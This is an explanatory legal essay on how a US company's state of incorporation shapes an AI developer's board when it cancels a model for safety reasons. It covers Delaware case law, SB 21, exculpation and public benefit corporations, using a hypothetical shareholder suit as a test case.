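# How the choice of corporate domicile shapes an AI board's freedom to put safety first

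## What the state of incorporation decides

In the United States, the founders of an ordinary business company choose the state where it is incorporated, even if it will have no office, factory or employee there. That state is the company's domicile, and its statutes and court decisions determine what the directors owe the company, which shareholders may sue them and how they can lose their seats. For a company that develops advanced AI, these rules matter most when the directors think a model is dangerous and delay or cancel it, even though it would have made money.

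Santistevan, Mencher and Dunshee, lawyers at the firm Cooley, wrote in August 2026 that companies used to choose their state of incorporation quietly when they formed or first sold shares to the public, and rarely reconsidered it. Most chose Delaware, which still had nearly 70% of the market for new listings in 2025, down from 81% in 2024. Nevada and Texas now compete with it, and all three states changed their company law in 2025 to attract or keep companies. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Summary of Recent Changes to Delaware, Nevada, and Texas Corporate Law* (2025), a law firm's memorandum to clients, describes the changes state by state.

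### The internal affairs doctrine

Domicile matters because of the internal affairs doctrine, under which courts anywhere in the country apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes among a company, its directors and its shareholders. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the US Supreme Court explained that a company might face conflicting demands if several states could regulate these relationships. Without the doctrine, a director of a company with shareholders in fifty states could owe fifty different sets of duties.

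The doctrine covers only those internal relationships. A Delaware company with its offices in San Francisco must still follow California employment law, and a person injured by its product in California can sue under California law. A state's safety rules for AI models also apply to any developer that does business there, wherever it is incorporated. Federal securities law applies to every listed company regardless of domicile, so a shareholder who bought shares because of a false statement about a model can sue for fraud.

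The doctrine also does not determine which court hears a dispute. A California judge may hear a Delaware company's internal dispute but must decide it under Delaware law. Many companies avoid this by naming an exclusive court in their charter or bylaws. For Delaware companies, that is usually the Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide cases without juries.

Section 2115 of California's Corporations Code applies some California rules, including those on directors' duty of care and the election of directors, to companies incorporated elsewhere if they do more than half their business in California and have more than half their voting shares held by Californians. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply the section to a Delaware company in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005). The section also exempts companies listed on the major exchanges, so at most it could affect a developer that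 is still private.

A company needs little more than paperwork to come under another state's law. Founders in California file a certificate of incorporation in Delaware, appoint an agent with an address there to receive legal papers, and pay Delaware a yearly tax. They then register in California as an out-of-state company. California's public record of Meta, which has its headquarters in Menlo Park, lists the company as "Formed In DELAWARE".

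A company can also change its state of incorporation later. Google incorporated in California in September 1998 and reincorporated in Delaware in August 2003, according to *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report from its parent company, Alphabet. An acquisition can bring a company under a parent incorporated in another state. SpaceX, Elon Musk's Texas-incorporated rocket company, bought his AI company xAI on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026).

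In a corporate group, the parent's domicile is usually the one that matters to outside investors. Google DeepMind grew out of a London company, but the public holds shares in its parent, Alphabet, and those shareholders can elect or sue Alphabet's directors.

### Where the main developers are incorporated

Most of the large US developers are Delaware corporations, and two of those are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its stock market listing, gives the company's public purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. OpenAI is also a PBC (Ortutay, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*,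 2026).

| Company | Main office | Domicile | Kind of corporation | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | San Francisco | Delaware | Public benefit | Reorganisation of October 2025 |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | Delaware | Public benefit | Registration statement, October 2026 |
| Alphabet (Google) | Mountain View, California | Delaware | Ordinary | Quarterly report, June 2026 |
| Meta | Menlo Park, California | Delaware | Ordinary | Quarterly report, March 2026 |
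| Amazon | Seattle | Delaware | Ordinary | Move from Washington, 1996 |
| Microsoft | Redmond, Washington | Washington | Ordinary | Move from Delaware, 1993 |
| SpaceX (with xAI) | Starbase, Texas | Texas | Ordinary | Registration statement, June 2026 |

Meta was discussing a move to Texas or another state in early 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Babu's *Meta in talks to reincorporate in Texas or another state, exit Delaware*. A year later, Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) still listed Delaware as its state of incorporation. OpenAI applied for a listing in June 2026, but the filing was confidential, according to the headline of CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so investors could not yet read about its governance in a prospectus, as they can for Anthropic.

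### What directors owe, and how closely judges look

One of the two basic duties directors owe the company is the duty of care, which requires them to decide on adequate information and with proper attention. For a board weighing a dangerous model, that would mean reading the safety evaluations, questioning the people who ran them, hearing staff who disagree and taking as long as the matter allows. In the best-known case on the subject, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Trans Union's directors had approved the company's sale at a single meeting of about two hours, with no written study of the price. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had breached the duty, although nobody accused them of dishonesty.

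The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company, not for a private interest. Directors breach it if they steer a contract to a family business or knowingly neglect their responsibilities. Delaware's judges developed the oversight duty from the second kind of breach. It requires a board to set up a system for reporting serious risks and to act on its warnings.

A board that cancels a model to spare the company lawsuits is plainly acting "for the company." If it cancels the model to protect strangers at the shareholders' expense, whether it is acting for the company depends on the state of incorporation and on whether the company is a public benefit corporation (PBC).

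Directors can breach their duties without a court finding that they did. Judges start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis and for the company. Delaware's judges developed the rule case by case, while Nevada has written it into its statute in nearly the same words, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. The rule keeps courts from reviewing the merits of business decisions, because judges are not business experts and directors who feared a lawsuit after every failed decision would stop taking risks that shareholders want them to take. To rebut the presumption, a shareholder has to present specific facts showing, for instance, that the directors had a conflict of interest, were grossly careless in informing themselves or acted in bad faith. Without such facts, the judge normally dismisses the case before the shareholder can question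 anyone under oath.

Delaware courts use two stricter reviews. The milder one, enhanced scrutiny, applies mainly to takeover defences and sales of control, where directors may be tempted to protect their own positions. The judge asks whether the directors acted reasonably. A board that fights off a bidder must show that it had reasonable grounds to see a threat and that its response was proportionate (*Unocal*, 1985). A board that sells control must seek the best price reasonably available (*Revlon*, 1986).

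Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 shows how this can bind a board. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to police the public square, but that his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. That may slightly overstate the duty. In *Air Products v. Airgas* (2011), a Delaware judge let a board hold out against a well-priced bid because the directors believed, on good grounds, that the company was worth more. The Twitter directors in Gadinis's example had no such belief, and concern for the public is a much weaker ground for refusing money in an ordinary corporation.

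Entire fairness is the strictest standard of review. It applies when the decision-makers have a conflict of interest, such as when a controlling shareholder (one with enough votes to choose the board or direct its decisions) buys out the others. The defendants lose the presumption in their favor and must prove that both the process and the price were fair. The standard of review often settles the case, because a decision that easily survives under the business judgment rule may fail when the defendants have to justify it. The choice of state can matter as much. According to a chart on Cooley GO, the firm's website for start-ups, Nevada courts may use only the business judgment rule.

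### Suits, orders and money

A breach of duty usually harms the company directly and its shareholders only through the value of their shares. The claim then belongs to the company, so a shareholder who wants to pursue it must bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any recovery goes to the company. Since the board normally decides whether the company sues, the shareholder must first ask the directors to act or, in Delaware, persuade a judge that asking would be pointless because too many of them are compromised. Shareholders can sue directly over their own injuries, such as a blocked vote or a misleading statement before a merger. Delaware courts distinguish the two kinds of suit by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the remedy, a test set in *Tooley v. Donaldson* (2004). The distinction matters because the hurdles to a derivative suit stop many claims at the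 start.

A shareholder who sues may seek damages or an injunction. Damages compensate for a loss, and the directors themselves pay them, at least nominally. An injunction forbids or compels an act. For example, a judge can halt a merger until shareholders have more information. Rules that shield directors from damages generally don't prevent injunctions, so a court can still undo a board's decision even if the directors owe no damages.

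Three layers of protection shield directors from having to pay personally, and the first is exculpation. After *Van Gorkom* alarmed directors and their insurers, Delaware's legislature in 1986 allowed companies to adopt a charter clause freeing directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care. The clause does not cover disloyalty or bad faith. In Nevada, the statute itself provides the protection. Santistevan and colleagues explain that a plaintiff seeking damages there generally has to prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law.

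Indemnity is the company's promise to cover its directors' legal costs and, in some cases, what they must pay. In a derivative suit, damages go to the company, so indemnity would mean giving a director the company's own money to pay them. Delaware therefore lets the company cover the expenses of such a suit but not the judgment. Listed companies buy insurance for their directors and officers that covers much of what indemnity can't, though the usual policy excludes fraud and illegal personal gain once a court has finally established them.

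### Four questions in place of one

"Legally protected" is therefore too vague a description of a board that puts safety first. The phrase covers four questions, and a state's law can favor the board on one but work against it on another.

Whether someone can sue depends on the kind of suit, the demand a shareholder must first make to the board, any minimum shareholding, and access to documents. A shareholder who can inspect minutes before suing has a far better chance of finding facts that rebut the presumption, and inspection rights vary considerably by state.

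Whether a court will overturn the board's decision depends mostly on the standard of review and the judge's willingness to issue an order about a business matter.

Whether directors can be made to pay depends on exculpation, indemnity and insurance. It also depends on the directors' state of mind, because few of these protections apply once bad faith is proven.

**Can directors be replaced?** Shareholders may vote out directors even if they broke no duty. Whether they can do so depends mostly on the charter and on who holds the votes. Alphabet's Class B shares, most of them held by the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, carry ten votes each. Based on the company's July 2026 share counts, they make up about 7% of all shares but about 59% of the votes. SpaceX expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after its share offering, enough to choose the whole board.

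Anthropic divides the power to choose its directors. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of them, and a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on the rest. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* cites Anthropic's warning to investors that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. That difficulty, which looks like a drawback to an investor, protects a board that has just cancelled a product, so long as the trustees agree with the board.

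In private companies, venture capital firms normally take board seats along with their shares. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how these investors, once they control the board, can hire and fire senior managers and steer the sale of the company.

Directors can also lose their seats without any vote. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which then answered to no shareholders, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Within three days nearly 670 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman was back by November 22. Of the four directors Fan and Nguyen name besides Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, only Adam D'Angelo had a seat on the new board. The dispute's connection with safety is uncertain,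 since the board cited a lack of candour and the employees rejected the idea that OpenAI was moving too fast. No court had ruled against the directors, and a ruling in their favour would not have stopped employees from leaving.

### The test case

A hypothetical case can be used to compare the states. A listed AI developer worth $500 billion has finished a new model, and its managers forecast that the model will earn $8 billion in its first year. After reviewing the safety findings, the board permanently cancels the release. The shares fall 12%, reducing the company's value by $60 billion. That is seven and a half times the first-year forecast, so investors evidently expected the model to earn money for years. A pension fund with 0.2% of the shares, worth $1 billion before the announcement, has lost $120 million on paper. It sues the directors, asking the court to reverse the cancellation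 and make them pay for the company's loss.

The case comes in three versions, with the same model, the same fall in the shares and the same plaintiff.

- **Version A.** The minutes record that release would hurt the company itself, through liability, regulation and lost customers.
- **Version B.** The minutes record that the company would profit from release while the public bore the risk, and that the directors cancelled the model for the public's sake.
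- **Version C.** Two of the directors hold large stakes in a rival developer, which stands to gain customers when the model disappears.

In version A, the fund can argue little more than that the directors misjudged the danger or studied it badly. In B, it has a written statement that the board knowingly gave up the shareholders' profit, which puts the directors close to the position of Gadinis's imagined Twitter board. In C, the fund can attack the directors' motives whatever the minutes record. Even then, the definitions of a disinterested director that Delaware and Nevada adopted in 2025, which Sullivan & Cromwell set out, are awkward to apply. They depend on whether the director is a party to a transaction or has a material interest in it, and a board that cancels its own product has made no transaction with anyone.

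## Delaware: the ordinary corporation

Alphabet, Meta and Amazon are all ordinary Delaware corporations, so a shareholder who objected to the cancellation of an AI model would normally sue the directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery. The suit would probably end before trial. Its judges leave product decisions to the board unless the plaintiff can show that the directors had improper motives or failed to inform themselves adequately, and evidence of either usually has to come from the company's own files.

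### Getting the minutes

A careful plaintiff asks for documents before suing. Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporation Law lets a shareholder inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing for which the shareholder has some evidence. In March 2025 Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), which among other things limited these requests, as Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026) notes. Shareholders can now generally get only a fixed list of formal documents, including minutes of board and committee meetings, the papers directors received for their decisions, and directors' questionnaires about their independence. They can get e-mails mainly if the company kept no proper minutes.

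For a cancelled model, that list would cover the safety evaluations the directors saw and the minutes recording why they acted on them. Legal advice stays privileged, so the company can redact it.

### Asking the board first

A suit over a cancelled product is derivative, so the shareholder must first demand that the board sue or show that a demand would be futile. Delaware's test for futility comes from *United Food and Commercial Workers v. Zuckerberg* (2021), an earlier suit over Facebook. The judge asks whether each director gained a material personal benefit from the decision, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or depends on someone who gained such a benefit or faces such liability. If the answer is yes for at least half the board, the shareholder can sue without making a demand. On a board of ten, the shareholder needs specific facts about at least five directors.

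Exculpation makes this harder. If the charter frees directors from damages for carelessness, they do not face a substantial likelihood of liability for it. A suit alleging only that the board skimmed the safety evidence will therefore usually fail at this stage, before a judge considers how careless the directors were.

Shareholders rarely do better by asking the board to sue. Doing so concedes that the board can consider the request fairly, and the judge will then review only the board's refusal, under the business judgment rule. Most plaintiffs instead plead that a demand would be futile. A pension fund that brought a derivative suit against Amazon's directors lost in the Court of Chancery, and the Delaware Supreme Court (2025) affirmed on November 7 for the reasons the lower court had given.

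### Getting past the presumption

A plaintiff who survives the demand stage still has to rebut the business judgment rule's presumption. Carelessness rebuts it only if it amounts to gross negligence, which means something close to reckless indifference. A board might be grossly negligent if it cancelled a model because of a newspaper story without asking its own engineers for the test results, but not if it read the results and drew the wrong conclusion. Bad faith also rebuts the presumption. The Delaware Supreme Court's standard example, from a 2006 case about a severance payment at Disney, is a director who intentionally acts for some purpose other than the company's best interests.

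The remaining argument is waste, an exchange so lopsided that no reasonable person would agree to it. A cancelled release is hard to describe as waste because the company has exchanged nothing. It still owns the model and has avoided any liability the release would have brought.

### Whose interests count

If bad faith means pursuing the wrong purpose, a court has to know the right one. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, discussed this question at length in a case about Meta. James McRitchie, a shareholder, had sued the company's directors for making money in ways that damaged the rest of the economy. His complaint relied on leaked documents, including internal research linking Instagram to teenagers' mental health problems and memos describing how a change to Facebook's algorithm had raised engagement while making the site an angrier place. McRitchie pointed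 out that Meta had cited $5 billion of spending on safety but spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

McRitchie argued that directors owe duties to shareholders, and that prudent shareholders diversify. Institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and many of them are legally required to diversify. Over time, a diversified portfolio rises and falls with the whole economy, so these shareholders need Meta not to harm it. On this view, a director with a fortune in Meta shares has a conflict of interest, because profits earned at everybody else's expense benefit that director but hurt diversified shareholders. The directors would then have to prove that their decisions were entirely fair. McRitchie suggested applying this reasoning first to companies large enough to affect the whole economy.

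Laster dismissed *James McRitchie v. Mark Zuckerberg, et al* (2024), holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. He considered this rule so basic that no Delaware court had needed to state it, and he inferred it from earlier decisions. Courts had refused to extend directors' duties to creditors, or to shareholders in their role as employees. In merger cases, judges had never asked whether the seller's shareholders also owned shares in the buyer, though diversified investors very often do and so pay part of the takeover premium to themselves. Delaware judges also treat a director's large shareholding as a reason for trust, but it would be a conflict if directors owed their duties to shareholders as diversified investors.

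Laster called harm to outsiders a serious concern but thought regulation should deal with it, not corporate law. Delaware has about a million people, and a company that disliked its rules on pollution or social media could incorporate somewhere else. He also repeated a warning from the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock that if all the competitors in an industry produced less and charged more, a portfolio containing all of them might gain while the public lost. Delaware supports regulation with a firm rule that a director who knowingly has the company break the law for profit is disloyal, even if the profit exceeds the fine. If a state required AI developers to test models before release, a Delaware board could not choose to skip the tests and pay the penalty.

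McRitchie's theory would have helped a board that cancels a dangerous model. The pension fund in the test case presumably owns shares in hundreds of companies, and an accident that damaged all of them could easily cost it more than the $120 million it lost on one. Delaware law disregards the fund's interest in those other companies. Founders who want directors to consider it can say so in the charter, and Laster sketched three clauses that might achieve this, one of them modeled on the public benefit corporation.

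Directors of an ordinary corporation can consider employees, customers, the economy and society, as long as they do so for the sake of the company's long-term value. Laster wrote that a company whose conduct made it a "pariah" would not create durable value for anybody.

### Ford, craigslist, the Cubs and Disney

The best-known statement that companies exist for their shareholders comes from Michigan. By 1916 the Ford Motor Company had a large cash surplus, and Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends so that he could cut car prices and build a large new plant. He said he wanted to spread the benefits of industry to as many people as possible. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares and were building cars of their own, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court wrote that a business corporation is run "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that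 directors may choose the means to that end but can't replace that end with another. It ordered Ford to pay out more than $19 million, but lifted the trial judge's ban on building the plant, saying that judges are not business experts.

Delaware's closest equivalent is the fight over craigslist, the classified advertising site. Craig Newmark, its founder, and James Buckmaster, its chief executive, ran it largely as a community service, with almost all advertisements free and about 34 employees. eBay, which owned 28.4% of the shares, launched a competing site in 2007 and refused to sell its stake. On January 1, 2008, the two men, who owned the rest, responded by adopting a rights plan, which makes it prohibitively expensive to buy more than a set number of shares. They also offered new shares to any shareholder who gave the company a right of first refusal over its holding. eBay declined,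 which cut its stake to 24.9%. Finally, they staggered the directors' terms so that eBay could no longer elect a director by itself.

Newmark and Buckmaster defended the rights plan as a way to keep craigslist's public-service culture alive after their deaths, when eBay might buy shares from their heirs. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster* (2010), Chandler cancelled the plan and the share issue. He wrote that pursuing the interests of non-shareholders "must lead at some point to value for stockholders", and found that the plan did not do so. Founders who choose a for-profit corporation accept the duties that come with it. But he upheld the staggered board under the business judgment rule.

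Neither judgment required the company to sell more. Ford went on cutting prices, and craigslist's advertisements stayed free, since eBay hadn't asked the court to change that and Chandler didn't suggest that it could have. In both cases the defendants controlled the company and used that control against a minority shareholder that also competed with them. A decision to cancel an AI model looks more like craigslist's decision to keep advertisements free than like its rights plan.

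*Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968) is closer to the AI case because the plaintiff did attack a product decision. By the 1960s every major-league baseball team except the Chicago Cubs played home games at night. Philip Wrigley, the Cubs' president, refused to install lights. He believed that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood around the park, according to Quimbee's *Shlensky v. Wrigley*. William Shlensky, a 27-year-old lawyer with two shares, sued in 1966 to force him to install them, according to a history by the Illinois Courts. He alleged that the team was losing money because it had no evening crowds, and that Wrigley had admitted he did not care whether lights would make money.

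Shlensky lost because an Illinois appellate court would not second-guess directors without fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest, according to H2O's *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, an online casebook. The judges also suggested business reasons that Wrigley might have had. A run-down district could keep spectators away, and the company had an interest in the value of its park. The Cubs' company was a Delaware corporation, according to Study Buddy Pro's *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, a student case summary, and the judges relied partly on Delaware precedents.

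In the 2023 Disney case, the court applied the same deference to a political dispute. In March 2022 Disney first kept quiet about a Florida bill restricting classroom discussion of sexual orientation and gender identity, then opposed it after employees protested. Florida's politicians took away Disney's control of the special district around its theme park. Disney's shares fell from $145.70 on March 1 to $91.84 by mid-July. Kenneth Simeone, a shareholder, demanded records to investigate whether the directors had put their own politics ahead of the company.

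In *Kenneth T. Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2023) refused Simeone's demand. She found that he was criticising a business decision and that a fall in the share price was not evidence of wrongdoing. She also found that some directors' involvement with a gay rights organisation did not give them a conflict of interest, and that the board could reasonably think keeping faith with its workforce was "rationally related" to long-term value. She gave weight to minutes showing that the board held a special meeting on the subject the day before Disney's chief executive announced the company's opposition. She further found that the purposes stated in Simeone's demand were his lawyers' and not his own.

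By the same reasoning, a director who sits on the board of an AI safety charity would not have a conflict of interest in voting to cancel a model. A company that expected its best researchers to resign over a release could count that as a cost to shareholders, as Disney did with its animators' anger.

### Must directors maximise profit?

The common claim that the law requires directors to maximise profit is partly right about what directors should aim at and mostly wrong about what courts enforce. Lawyers call the duty directors should meet the standard of conduct, and the test a judge applies afterwards the standard of review. Under the standard of conduct, as Laster described it, directors must try to increase the company's long-term value for its shareholders. They don't have to maximise this year's profit or follow a fixed timetable, and they must obey the law even when breaking it would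 be profitable. The standard of review for an ordinary product decision is the business judgment rule, under which some rational reason to think the company would benefit is normally enough.

A shareholder can't win merely by proving that release would have been more profitable. Some writers therefore treat shareholder value as a slogan without legal force. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, has accused them of pretending. He argues that directors must make shareholders' welfare their end and may serve others only as a means to it. Strine is right about the duty, but courts enforce it so loosely that almost any board can put safety first if it believes safety is good for the company. Directors lose that freedom mainly when they admit that they were not trying to benefit the company at all.

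### What exculpation covers

Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporate statute authorizes exculpation clauses, but these cannot protect directors from liability for disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law, unlawful dividends or share repurchases, or transactions from which they drew an improper personal benefit. Since 2022 companies have been able to protect senior officers too, but only against direct claims. In a derivative suit, a chief executive could therefore owe damages for gross negligence while the directors who approved the same decision owed nothing.

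The clause protects directors individually, but not a controlling shareholder in that role. In a 2015 case over Cornerstone Therapeutics, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a plaintiff seeking damages must allege disloyalty or bad faith against each independent director, even when a conflict elsewhere on the board subjects the transaction to entire fairness review.

Laster identified the limit on exculpation that matters most for safety decisions when he rejected Meta's argument that its exculpation clause defeated McRitchie's claims whatever the directors' duties were. If McRitchie had been right about whom directors must serve, then directors who deliberately served somebody else "conceivably acted in bad faith", and the clause would not have applied. This did not hurt Meta because its directors were serving the right people. But by the same reasoning, an ordinary corporation's board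 could lose the clause's protection if it deliberately serves the public instead of the shareholders.

### Conflicts of interest after SB 21

SB 21 also rewrote the conflict-of-interest rules in section 144 of the statute. Its sponsors were responding to fears that companies would leave the state, which lawyers called "DExit". Delaware's Supreme Court had just made leaving easier by holding in *Maffei v. Palkon* that the business judgment rule applies to a board's decision to move to Nevada.

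The new rules give conflicted transactions a safe harbour from damages and injunctions if the company follows certain steps. For deals with a controlling shareholder, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2026) sets out two options. Either an informed majority of a committee with at least two disinterested directors approves the deal in good faith, or a majority of the informed, disinterested minority shareholders does. Only a transaction that takes the company private needs both. Case law previously required both for other deals with a controller as well, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*.

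Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of the power company Clearway Energy, challenged SB 21 soon after it passed. He claimed that Clearway had overpaid its majority shareholder for an asset related to a wind project in Idaho, which it bought for $117 million according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. Rutledge argued that the safe harbours took away the Court of Chancery's power over such claims, a power Delaware's constitution protects, and that applying them to past deals destroyed a claim he already had. SB 21 applied to every earlier transaction unless a suit over it was pending or finished by February 17, 2025.

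On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments in *Rutledge v. Clearway* (Paul, Weiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*). On the constitutional point, it reasoned that the Court of Chancery still hears the claims and that the legislature had changed only the standard of review and the remedies. On the past deals, it held that Rutledge could still pursue his suit and had no property right in the law staying the same. The ruling covered sections 1 and 3 of SB 21 (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor*, 2026), so it did not address the limits on inspecting records in section 2. In *Open for Business*, Bell, Kristy and colleagues (2026) read the decision as part of a wider effort by the state's courts and legislature to protect its reputation with business.

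Whether the safe harbours cover a cancelled product depends on who has the conflict. For a controlling shareholder, the statute covers acts that give the controller a benefit other shareholders don't get, even if the controller and the company have made no deal. If Mark Zuckerberg owned a private AI firm that would profit when Meta dropped a model, a committee of two disinterested Meta directors could remove the legal risk by approving the cancellation. For an ordinary director, the statute covers only acts that involve the director or another firm in which the director has an interest. Cancelling a model probably doesn't "involve" a competitor that merely gains customers from it.

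### When the company is for sale

Directors have the least room to protect the public when they sell control of the company. In 1985 Revlon's board was trying to escape a takeover by Ron Perelman's company, Pantry Pride. Revlon had earlier given shareholders notes, a form of debt, in exchange for some of their shares, and the notes had since lost value. Pantry Pride was offering $56.25 a share and had promised to top any competing bid. The board nevertheless accepted $57.25 from Forstmann Little, a private equity firm, on terms that shut Pantry Pride out. In return, Forstmann agreed to support the price of the notes.

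The duty to seek the best price comes from *Revlon*, where the Delaware Supreme Court held that the board had wrongly put the noteholders first. Helping them might have been good for a company that would need to borrow again, but Revlon was about to lose its independence, so helping them could no longer benefit its shareholders. Directors take on the same duty when a company is to be broken up, or when a deal gives a single buyer control of a widely held company. A merger between two widely held companies that is paid for in shares normally doesn't trigger it.

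Cancelling a model is not a sale of the company, so it does not trigger the *Revlon* duty. After a 12% fall in the share price, however, a bidder might offer to buy the company and release the model. The board could refuse a price it reasonably thought too low, as in *Airgas*, but the bidder's recklessness would be a weaker ground for refusal. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted in 1990 that Time's directors could protect the journalistic culture of their magazines, but Chandler called that acceptance a "muted embrace" and would not extend it to craigslist.

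If the directors agreed to a cash sale, a bidder's promise to keep the model locked away would not allow them to accept its lower bid. They could consider a buyer's safety record only where it affected what shareholders would receive, for instance if regulators were likely to block a sale to the riskier buyer.

### How shareholders remove directors

In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote can remove a director with or without cause. If the board has staggered terms, they need cause, such as misconduct, unless the charter provides otherwise, and disagreement with a safety decision is not cause. Shareholders may also have to wait, because between annual meetings they can vote only at a special meeting or by written consent, and charters often restrict both. If a company goes thirteen months without an annual meeting, a judge may order one. Courts apply enhanced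 scrutiny when directors change election rules to keep their seats.

The three companies differ in who controls the board. Zuckerberg held only 13.6% of Meta's equity when Laster decided the McRitchie case, but his ten-vote shares gave him a majority of the votes. Meta's directors could cancel a model with his support, whatever the other shareholders thought, but would have trouble cancelling one he wanted released. Alphabet's founders have similar control if they vote together. Amazon has one class of ordinary shares with one vote each, so its large institutional investors could replace the board at an annual meeting.

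Replacing the board matters because no board can bind the next one. New directors could release the model at their first meeting, and the business judgment rule would protect that decision too, provided they took the warnings on file seriously enough to satisfy their oversight duty.

### The test case in Delaware

Suppose the developer has ten directors, an exculpation clause in its charter and no controlling shareholder. The pension fund first asks for the minutes and then files a derivative suit.

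In version A, where the minutes record the danger to the company itself, the suit should end on a motion to dismiss. None of the directors gained personally. The fund may argue that they overestimated the legal risk, but that is a disagreement about business. If it argues that they studied the evidence too quickly, the exculpation clause means the fund must first demand that the board bring the claim. The recorded reason adds little protection, because without it a judge would still presume good faith and could easily see avoiding lawsuits and regulators as a rational purpose.

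In version B the minutes hurt the directors, because a judge who might otherwise have imagined a business reason now has the board's own statement that there was none. That statement gives the fund a credible basis for inspecting more records. It also suggests bad faith by every director who voted for it, so more than half the board may face a substantial likelihood of liability, in which case the fund need not make a demand. It rebuts the business judgment presumption and takes the case outside the exculpation clause. Indemnity is also in doubt, since Delaware allows it only for people who acted in good faith.

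A board could honestly reach that position. Suppose the market values the company at $500 billion with the model and $440 billion without it, and that release carries some chance of an accident that would bankrupt the company and cause $10 trillion of damage in all. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so release is worth the risk to them as long as the chance of an accident is below 12%, the point at which the expected value of the company falls to $440 billion (88% of $500 billion). If everyone's losses are counted, leaving aside the model's benefits to its users, the $60 billion gain is worth the risk only when that chance is below 0.6%. If the board put the risk at 3%, then on these figures canceling the release would be better for the public but worse for the shareholders.

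Real boards don't have such figures. Directors who honestly believe that the risk is uncertain and possibly large, and that even a smaller accident could lose the company customers, staff and permission to operate, are in version A and can say so. They can also record their concern for the public alongside those reasons, as Disney's directors considered their employees. They can't safely write that they are making the decision even though shareholders will lose by it. Nor can they safely give a business reason they don't believe, because false minutes are evidence of bad faith.

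The fund would still be far from winning in version B. Delaware courts appear never to have made directors pay damages for withdrawing a profitable product to protect the public, and Laster's remark about bad faith concerned a theory he had rejected. Shlensky accused Wrigley of something similar, and the Illinois judges found business reasons for Wrigley's decision anyway. Winning would also be worth little to the fund, since ten directors could pay the company only a tiny fraction of $60 billion. A judge would be very reluctant to order the release of a model that the board considered dangerous, and would more likely tell the directors to decide again with the shareholders' interests in mind. Even so, the suit might well survive a motion to dismiss, and directors who face years of litigation and can't be sure of indemnity have a strong reason to settle.

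In version C, only the two directors with stakes in the rival developer have a personal interest that other shareholders don't share. Two conflicted directors out of ten are too few to excuse demand, and they normally leave the business judgment presumption intact unless they dominated the others or hid their holdings. If the two stayed out of the discussion and the vote, the fund would probably lose. If they concealed their stakes and pressed for cancellation, the fund could pursue them for disloyalty, and exculpation would not protect them. If five directors were conflicted, the fund would not have to make a demand, and the defendants might have to prove that the cancellation was entirely fair, which would be hard because there was no price.

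## Delaware public benefit corporations and Anthropic

The directors in version B got into trouble because their minutes recorded that they had cancelled a model for the public's sake. In a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), the same minutes would mostly help them, because directors there have to consider the public as well as the shareholders. Delaware introduced the form in 2013. Nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs trade on public markets or plan to soon, according to *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a client note from the law firm Weil. Anthropic joined them on November 19, 2026. Its expected value of $1.5 trillion would make it the most valuable PBC in the world, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, published by KSL, on its registration statement.

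### What the statute requires

The rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporate statute, collected in Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Ordinary Delaware law applies wherever these sections don't change it, so a shareholder still has to request documents and get past the demand stage in the usual way.

A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The statute defines this as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Both holding back a dangerous product and inventing a useful one fit this definition.

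Section 365(a) requires the board to balance the company's stated public benefit with the interests of the shareholders and of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Directors can't ignore any of the three, but the section doesn't specify how much of the shareholders' money they should give up to protect other people from a given risk.

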